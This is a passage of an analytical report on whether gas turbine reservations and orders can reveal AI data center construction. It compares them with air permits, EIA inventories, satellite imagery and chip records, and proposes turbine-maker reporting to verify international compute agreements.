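Orders had weakened earlier, after power prices fell and the energy trader Enron collapsed in December 2001. That month, GE's chief executive, Jeff Immelt, told analysts that turbine orders might decline a "little" the next year, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GE foresees turbine order slowdown in 2003* (2001). By March 2002, GE was telling investors to expect turbine sales to fall in 2003 (GE, 2002).

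In September 2003, GE's power chief, John Rice, expected the industry to receive no more than 50 GW of new orders a year in 2003 and 2004, half the 2002 figure, according to Modern Power Systems' *GE shows the H turbine to the world*. CNN Money (2003) reported that the slump had already reduced GE's total revenue in the first quarter of that year.

A count of all the turbines that American buyers canceled is hard to find. In the third quarter of 2002, payments from customers who terminated their contracts added $57 million, after costs, to GE's pre-tax profit (GE, 2002). That figure doesn't show how many turbines they canceled, but it shows that a maker can profit from cancellations. Healthy profits at a turbine maker are therefore poor evidence that its customers are building their plants. GE's power division increased its profit by 29% in 2002, to about $6.3 billion, as the market was starting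 to decline.

An earlier warning sign appeared in GE's operating cash flow, which the company reported both with and without progress collections, the payments that customers make before delivery. The difference implies that these payments added about $3.4 billion to cash flow in 2001 and reduced it by about $5.1 billion in 2002, as GE delivered equipment that customers had partly paid for and collected less in new advances. The figures cover the whole company, including aircraft engines, but turbines probably explain much of the swing. GE Vernova's cash flow has shown no such reversal so far.

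Most of the turbines shipped in those years ended up in power plants, though many plants ran far below capacity for years. Several plant owners went bankrupt, including NRG and Mirant in 2003 and Calpine in 2005. NRG survived, and in 2025 it reserved two 7HA turbines.

### How the present boom compares

The world market is about as large now as it was at the earlier peak. Rice's remark implies about 100 GW of orders in 2002, and Siemens Energy now expects 110 to 120 GW of annual additions in the coming years. The market was much smaller in between, and in early 2018 GE was preparing for a year in which it could be as small as 30 GW, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2018).

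Buyers made large advance payments in the earlier boom and still canceled, so the deposits often cited as a reason to trust today's order books don't guarantee that buyers will keep their orders. Buyers may now be paying earlier, however. Turbomachinery Magazine now describes a nonrefundable payment before the firm order as standard, and that requirement should discourage some speculative buyers.

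The buyers are a stronger reason for confidence. The companies that failed in the early 2000s had borrowed heavily and depended on the price of power. About 80% of GE Vernova's contracted gigawatts are now for traditional customers. The rest includes orders from hyperscalers, which have enough income to pay for plants even if power prices fall. If every data center customer dropped out, GE Vernova would still have about 98 GW under contract, almost five years of work at 20 GW a year.

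However, traditional customers include utilities that are expanding because of data centers, so a slump in AI would affect some of them too. Developers who reserve turbines before finding a tenant also look much like the independent power companies of 2000. Their projects could fail together if AI companies cut their plans, as the earlier companies' projects did when power prices fell.

The makers have been more careful about capacity. If GE's 323 turbines in 2002 averaged even 120 MW, they totaled about 39 GW, well above the 30 GW that GE Vernova plans to make in 2030. The company also expects to need some of that capacity for repairs. In July it had about 130 HA turbines running, and 325 commissioned or under contract. Each needs a major overhaul about every four years, so overhauls would rise from about 33 a year to 81 once all the turbines are running. That work would keep factories that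 make replacement parts busy even if new orders fell.

Turbine orders could peak while the total under contract is still growing. Wood Mackenzie expects US orders to peak in 2026, and Strazik said in July that GE Vernova's total under contract would keep growing through 2027. Both could be right. GE Vernova will sign about 65 GW in 2026 if it meets its latest forecast. If signings fell by half in 2027, to about 32 GW, and it shipped 22 GW, the total would still grow by 10 GW. Someone watching only that total could notice the peak in orders a year or more late.

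### Booking with several makers

A shortage can lead buyers to reserve more turbines than they need. A company that needs 1 GW but doubts that its first maker will deliver on time could reserve another 1 GW with a second maker, then drop whichever slot turned out worse. If buyers who needed 100 GW double-booked 30 GW of it, makers would have 130 GW of reservations. Longer queues would encourage more buyers to do the same. Once waits shortened, buyers would drop their extra slots at about the same time, and orders would fall much faster than the real demand for power.

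Deposits would not deter the richest buyers. The chips for a 1 GW campus could cost $15 billion. A second deposit of around $200 million would be a little over 1% of that, a reasonable price for reducing the risk that the chips sit idle.

A regulated utility has less freedom to do this because it has to justify the expense to its regulator. For example, GridLab (2026) reports that two Kentucky utilities acknowledged a $25 million reservation fee to GE Vernova in their application to build a plant due to start in 2030. This is probably the payment IEEFA attributed to an unnamed developer. If so, the turbine must arrive well before 2030, and the buyer is an ordinary utility.

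There is no good public evidence of how common double booking is now. *Ensuring Project Deadlines Are Met Through Timely Turbine Reservation*, from the German engineering firm Fichtner, describes companies reserving turbines as part of competitive bidding, before a full order. A buyer may well negotiate with several makers, but it creates a duplicate reservation only if it pays more than one of them. The low cancellations at GE Vernova and the quick conversions at Siemens Energy suggest that duplicates are not yet a large share of the total. But buyers would mostly keep duplicates until their preferred turbines were close to delivery, so the cancellations might not come until 2028 or later.

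Reservations can also rise without any increase in the number of planned plants. In June 2026, Siemens Energy's Christian Bruch said demand was now so high that European customers were willing to pay reservation fees, according to SupplyChainBrain's *AI Boom Has European Buyers Paying Extra to Secure Gas Turbines*. If these customers would previously have waited and placed a firm order, some of the growth in reservations reflects earlier commitments to the same plants.

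Any discount for failed projects is therefore a guess. If GE Vernova's 24 GW for data centers is split between reservations and firm orders in the same proportion as its June total, about 13 GW is reserved and 11 GW is on order. If 30% of the reservations and 5% of the orders fail, about 20 GW will end up in working plants. If half of the reservations fail instead, about 17 GW will.

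## What turbine records add to permits, satellite images and chip tracking

A buyer may reserve a large turbine five to seven years before the power plant starts, earlier than most other evidence of an AI campus appears. The later evidence usually shows more clearly where the campus is, how big it is and who owns the chips. Turbine records are therefore most useful in a project's early years, and for telling which of the many announced plants have equipment on the way.

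The table compares a maker's private slot list with five other sources, for a gas-powered campus in the United States.

| Source | Owner | Site | Size | Usual lead before first power | Who can see it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maker's slot list | The buyer, who may not use the power | Often undecided at first | Number and model of turbines | Five to seven years | The maker |
| Air permit | The applicant, sometimes a little-known subsidiary | Exact | Each planned turbine and backup generator | Two to three years | Anyone, where the state posts it |
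| Federal generator inventory | The plant's owner and operator | Map coordinates | Capacity of each generator | Up to five years | Anyone |
| Utility filing | The utility, sometimes its customer | Usually exact | Plant capacity, sometimes the customer's load | Several years | Anyone, apart from redacted parts |
| Satellite image | Not visible | Exact | Buildings, cooling equipment and turbines | One to two years | Anyone, though sharp new images cost money |
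| Chip sales | The chips' owner, often a cloud company | Not recorded | Amount of computing | Weeks or months | Chip sellers, while outsiders estimate |

### Permits, the federal inventory and utility filings

Nearly every large American data center needs an air permit, because even one that runs on grid power keeps diesel generators for emergencies. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, permit applications often give the address, the owner, blueprints, the number of planned buildings, and the number and capacity of the generators. Backup capacity used to be a good guide to a data center's peak load, but many of the largest AI sites now install less backup than they would need to run at full power.

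Applying for a permit costs far less than a turbine deposit, so developers have probably planned much more capacity than they have reserved turbines for. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas identified 59 data centers with plans to generate about 90 GW of their own power. That is more than four times the total capacity of the 99 AI data centers Epoch AI tracks, which it estimates at 20.4 GW. GE Vernova had about 24 GW under contract for data centers in October 2026, so even with the other makers' orders, many of the 59 projects probably have no large turbines reserved. Some will use engines or other small machines, and some may never get equipment. The makers' lists of reserved production slots would show which developers had paid for a place in the queue, which no public source shows reliably.

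The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) keeps an inventory of the country's generators. According to its *Supporting Statement for Electric Power Surveys* (2026), more than 6,700 companies report on over 16,000 plants of at least 1 MW, and federal law makes reporting mandatory. Operators must list a planned gas unit if they expect it to start within five years, and must send monthly updates once it is within a year of starting.

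A heavy-duty turbine reserved in July 2026 would start up in 2032 or 2033, so it would first qualify for the inventory in 2027 or 2028. The plant would therefore appear on the slot list only about one or two years before it appears in the inventory, if the operator reports it as soon as it qualifies.

EIA's inventory covers a generator only if it, or the facility where it stands, has or expects a grid connection. That includes a behind-the-meter plant on a grid-connected campus, but not a plant on a campus with no connection and no plans for one. EIA also relies on operators to come forward, or finds them through trade publications and data services. A turbine maker's records would be a useful check, because the maker knows about a sale whether or not the plant will connect to the grid.

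The inventory could also help show how often planned turbines start up, which the makers' totals don't show. Its public files list proposed generators separately from those that companies canceled before completion. A researcher could follow every gas turbine on one year's proposed list through later editions. This would still miss reservations that buyers gave up before the plant qualified for the inventory. The capacities in the monthly files are best estimates, not commitments, so it would be better to count generators than megawatts.

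On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed a yearly survey of every American data center with at least 1 MW of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 1,400 responses and plans to start in 2027, though the notice does not make clear whether data centers would have to respond. The survey would include off-grid campuses, but EIA would publish only combined figures. It could therefore improve estimates of data center power use without helping anyone outside the agency locate individual sites.

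Utility filings are the best public evidence of which customer a plant is for, as Entergy's request for its Meta plants showed. They are much less useful for a campus that buys no power from a utility.

### How Epoch AI combines its sources

Epoch AI first finds data centers through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. Looking for one site sometimes leads its researchers to others. While searching for part of a Meta campus in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers.

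Researchers then examine satellite images, permits and company statements. Rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Images taken over several months show when workers clear the land, put on roofs and install the cooling equipment.

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives an estimate of the computing load. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and their fans, and estimates each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates:

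IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow given in a permit implies almost exactly the same capacity.

The method can also produce large errors. When Epoch AI mistook one type of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The group estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

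Independent sources help catch such errors. For OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power each building needs, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. It could check these estimates against equipment on the site, including the gas turbines. A manufacturer's delivery record would add a similar check, but by the time the turbines are delivered, they are already visible in satellite images.

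As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. In September it had covered 44% with 86 sites. Adding 13 more sites raised the share only slightly, partly because companies were also installing new chips elsewhere. Many of the missing sites are probably under 100 MW, and records of large turbines would reveal few of those.

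The records would help more with sites where construction has not started. Epoch AI includes a planned data center only after construction begins, so most of its forecasts reach two or three years ahead. GE Vernova already has the names of buyers whose plants will probably open in 2032 or 2033, but someone would still have to work out which of those plants will have a data center next door.

### Company claims and satellite images in Ajman and Memphis

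The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company statements and permits for two data centers with satellite images of the sites. It finds that company announcements, official timelines and permits cannot be relied on alone.

The first site is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna Data Centers planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. In October 2024 the company said it had broken ground, and a satellite image from the day before the announcement was consistent with this. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

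Khazna also delayed the data center's opening, first promising that it would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then saying in April 2025 that the first phase would be finished in December 2026. Neither problem would have appeared in a turbine maker's records, because a 100 MW data center would use less than a third of one 7HA.03's output, even after allowing for cooling, and could easily run on grid power.

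The second site is xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, where aerial photographs had shown 35 turbines. A satellite image from October 19, 2025, three months after the county permitted 15, showed only 12. Turbine sales records would have revealed little about this change, since xAI rented much of the equipment.

The Memphis case also shows that information from a utility can make power estimates more precise. In 2024 the city's utility published a map of two substations at the site, with capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW. A third substation, about the same size as the larger one, later appeared in images, so an analyst could guess that it would also supply about 150 MW. The utility confirmed this in May 2025, when it said that xAI was receiving 150 MW and would get another 150 MW that fall. Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, which included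 the correct figure but was much less precise.

The Federation of American Scientists concluded that satellite images are better for following a known site than for finding a new one. The outside of a data center can look like many other large buildings, and its chips are not visible. Free images are sharp enough to show cleared land, but detailed ones cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so searching a whole region at high resolution would be expensive. Analysts can use turbine records, permits and news reports to decide where to look.

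### The smallest cluster each method could find

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about satellites. They conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The limit is mainly due to cooling equipment. A 10 MW data center can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that would look out of place on a building that size. A 1 MW data center can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A 100 kW data center, enough for 100 H100s, fits in a shipping container.

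The 10 MW figure comes from a single program that classifies satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Recognizing a data center in an image is easier than searching a country for one. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 large buildings would produce 1,000 false alarms. By comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. The two studies are compatible if satellite images can usually confirm a large data center but investigators need other evidence to narrow the search.

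Chip records have a different limit, because they don't identify the owner of every chip. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one H100) rather than physical chips. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to owners in China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

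Ownership records do not identify the chips' users either. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that its estimates count chips rented to an AI developer as the cloud company's, so most of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use is listed under other companies' names. Five companies control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing, so the owners are fairly easy to list, but that list gives little information about any one campus. Turbine records have the same weakness, as Kilby showed.

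Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if someone is actively hiding them, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. The table shows how little of a large turbine's output these sites would need at 1.3 kilowatts per H100.

| H100-equivalents | Power needed | Share of one 7HA.03 in simple cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3% |
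| 100,000 | 130 MW | 30% |
| 330,000 | 430 MW | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,300 MW | Three turbines, with no spare |

With newer chips, the shares are even smaller. Epoch AI now estimates that Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW of IT power and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 0.84 kW per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 105 MW, including an extra quarter for cooling.

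Large-turbine records could therefore help find a hidden cluster only if it had several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, more than ten times the smallest size that satellites can usually recognize. Some proposed agreements would apply to far smaller clusters. One that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require monitoring of clusters with 16 or more H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s needs about 21 kilowatts, so a single 7HA.03 turbine could power about 20,000 of them.

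### From a random gigawatt to a probable data center

Most investigators will be looking at companies that are not hiding, and will have several weak pieces of evidence about each order, which are convenient to combine using odds. Suppose 20% of reserved gigawatts are for data centers, in line with GE Vernova's figure for its total. The odds that a randomly chosen gigawatt is for a data center are then 1 to 4.

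To be 80% sure, an investigator needs odds of 4 to 1. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often that evidence occurs with data center plants than with other plants. The evidence must therefore be 16 times likelier for a data center:

1/4 × 16 = 4

One fact will rarely be enough, but several together can be. The percentages in this example are invented, and each row covers only the plants that match the rows above it.

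| Evidence | Share of data center plants | Share of other plants | Multiplier | New odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The turbine is for a 60-hertz grid | 100% | 50% | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| The buyer is a private developer | 80% | 20% | 4 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| The plant will start without a grid connection | 40% | 4% | 10 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

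A turbine maker's slot list contains the first two facts but may not contain the third. That fact is more likely to come from a permit or a grid operator's records. On these numbers, someone with only the list would get no further than 67% and would be wrong about one gigawatt in three.

CPV's plant in West Texas would be mistaken for a data center plant, since CPV is a private developer that needs 60-hertz turbines. But the plant is planned to supply the grid from the start. In the example, 60% of data center plants and 96% of other plants start with a grid connection, so the probability that CPV's plant is for a data center would fall from 67% to about 56%. The state loan should lower it much further, because it supports plants that serve the Texas grid.

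The answer also depends on what counts as a turbine for a data center. If a quarter of the gigawatts sold to traditional customers will serve data centers through the grid, the starting share is about 40% instead of 20%. The odds are then 2 to 3, and evidence needs to be only six times as likely with a data center as without one to raise the probability to 80%. But the investigator would learn less from reaching 80%, because many of those gigawatts would serve data centers only in part. The probability of an AI cluster could also be lower than the probability of a data center, because some data centers do other work.

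The multiplication gives the wrong odds if someone counts the same evidence twice. Ten news stories based on one press release should change the odds about as much as the press release alone. Location and grid connection can also overlap as evidence, since plants without a grid connection may be more common in Texas than elsewhere.

### When the builder hides

The starting odds are far worse for a secret project. If 1 GW of GE Vernova's 122 GW were for a hidden cluster, the odds that a randomly chosen gigawatt was for that cluster would be 1 to 121. To be 80% sure, an investigator would need evidence that was 484 times as likely to appear if the gigawatt was for the hidden cluster as if it was for an ordinary plant. Buyer type and turbine model could not provide evidence that strong, especially since a careful builder would choose a buyer and a model that looked normal.

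Buying turbines through a utility would be the simplest way to hide that they were for an AI data center. The utility would have a real site, grid connection and customers, and the turbine maker might honestly record the purchase as an ordinary utility sale. In an American state with public hearings, the utility would have to explain why it needed the plant, and opponents could question its demand forecast. A state-owned utility in a country without such hearings could avoid disclosing the real reason.

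A shell company would hide a power plant's owner better than its location, because the turbine's maker has to deliver a machine weighing hundreds of tons, send engineers to commission it and later supply parts. If the maker monitors the turbine remotely, it might also notice the load swings caused by large training runs, though the plant's builder could smooth these with batteries. Someone who wanted to avoid dealing with the maker could buy a finished turbine from another owner and have an independent firm maintain it, but repairs would take longer.

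The builder may not need a turbine, because a government could close or shrink a factory and give its power supply to a data center next door. A large aluminum smelter, for example, can use several times as much power as a cluster of 100,000 H100s. The utility's records would show much the same large, steady load as before. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines can all look like data centers in electricity records. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW.

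This is probably the most serious gap in using turbine records to detect cheating, because the cheater doesn't need false documents at the turbine maker or have to wait five years or more for a turbine. Chip records would still help, but they also have gaps, since Epoch AI has to estimate smuggled chips in China separately from those bought through official channels.

### A country with its own turbine makers

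China could buy from a domestic maker, Dongfang Electric, instead of the three large makers. Three of Dongfang's 50 MW turbines could power 100,000 H100s, with a fourth as a spare. A domestic sale might leave no record that a foreign government or company could see.

When a Chinese firm builds turbines to a foreign design, as Dongfang does with a Mitsubishi model, the foreign company could learn roughly how many are built if it receives a fee for each one or supplies some of the hottest parts. The foreign company would not necessarily know where each turbine went, and China could switch to its own designs for any project it wanted to hide.

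Gas turbines also matter less in China's power system. China gets most of its electricity from coal, makes its own steam turbines and has been adding several hundred gigawatts of generating capacity a year, much of it solar and wind. A secret 130 MW cluster would be too small to notice in that total. So if Chinese AI companies have placed no orders with the three large gas turbine makers, that is almost no evidence about what the AI companies are building.

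Other methods work better there. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment, company disclosures and what is known about the chips to estimate that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. This shows that outsiders can estimate the size of a known Chinese data center, but Huawei was not hiding the site, so it doesn't show that they could find a secret one.

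The estimate suggests that Chinese chips make a cluster harder to hide. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power for each H100-equivalent, two and a half times as much as Colossus 2. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents built like Horinger would need about 210 MW, not counting cooling, and so would have more cooling equipment visible in satellite images. A builder with smuggled Nvidia chips could avoid much of this disadvantage.

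### What makers would have to share under an agreement

To help verify an agreement, makers would have to report each turbine separately instead of publishing quarterly totals. A useful entry would include the turbine's model, output and planned delivery date, its serial number once assigned, the legal buyer, and the people or companies that control the buyer. The maker would add the site and the user of the power when it learned them. It would also have to report when a buyer signed a firm order, moved to a later slot, sold the slot or canceled, but it could keep prices secret.

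The makers could give these lists to their own governments, mainly those of the United States, Germany and Japan, without showing them to the public or to one another. The governments would then pass the entries to an international inspection body. But China would have little reason to trust an American list of GE Vernova's sales unless inspectors could check it, perhaps by counting turbines as they leave the factories and comparing serial numbers with the list. At recent order rates, the world's makers probably sell no more than about a thousand heavy-duty turbines a year, a manageable number compared with 20 million AI chips.

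With turbine records, inspectors could match each turbine to a declared power plant or data center. If a turbine had no declared destination, or its plant produced much more power than the plant's known customers used, inspectors could ask for an explanation or a visit. Satellite images would show whether the turbine was where the buyer said it was.

A complete list would be sensitive because rivals could use it to learn where companies planned to build several years ahead, and attackers could use it to choose targets. One compromise would be for each maker to give inspectors a digital fingerprint of its list every quarter, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered the list. The maker would reveal individual entries only when inspectors had questions about a particular site. This would protect most buyers and keep the maker from changing old entries without being noticed,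 but inspectors could not search the list for suspicious buyers they didn't already know about.

Doosan, Ansaldo and the Chinese manufacturers would have to report on the same terms as the three large makers, and China would have to let inspectors check its factories just as the United States would. Sellers of engines and aeroderivative turbines would also have to take part, since a builder could otherwise replace one large turbine with dozens of small machines. A threshold based on a site's total capacity, such as 50 MW, would make this harder than one based on the size of each machine. Rental companies would have to report every time they moved a turbine.
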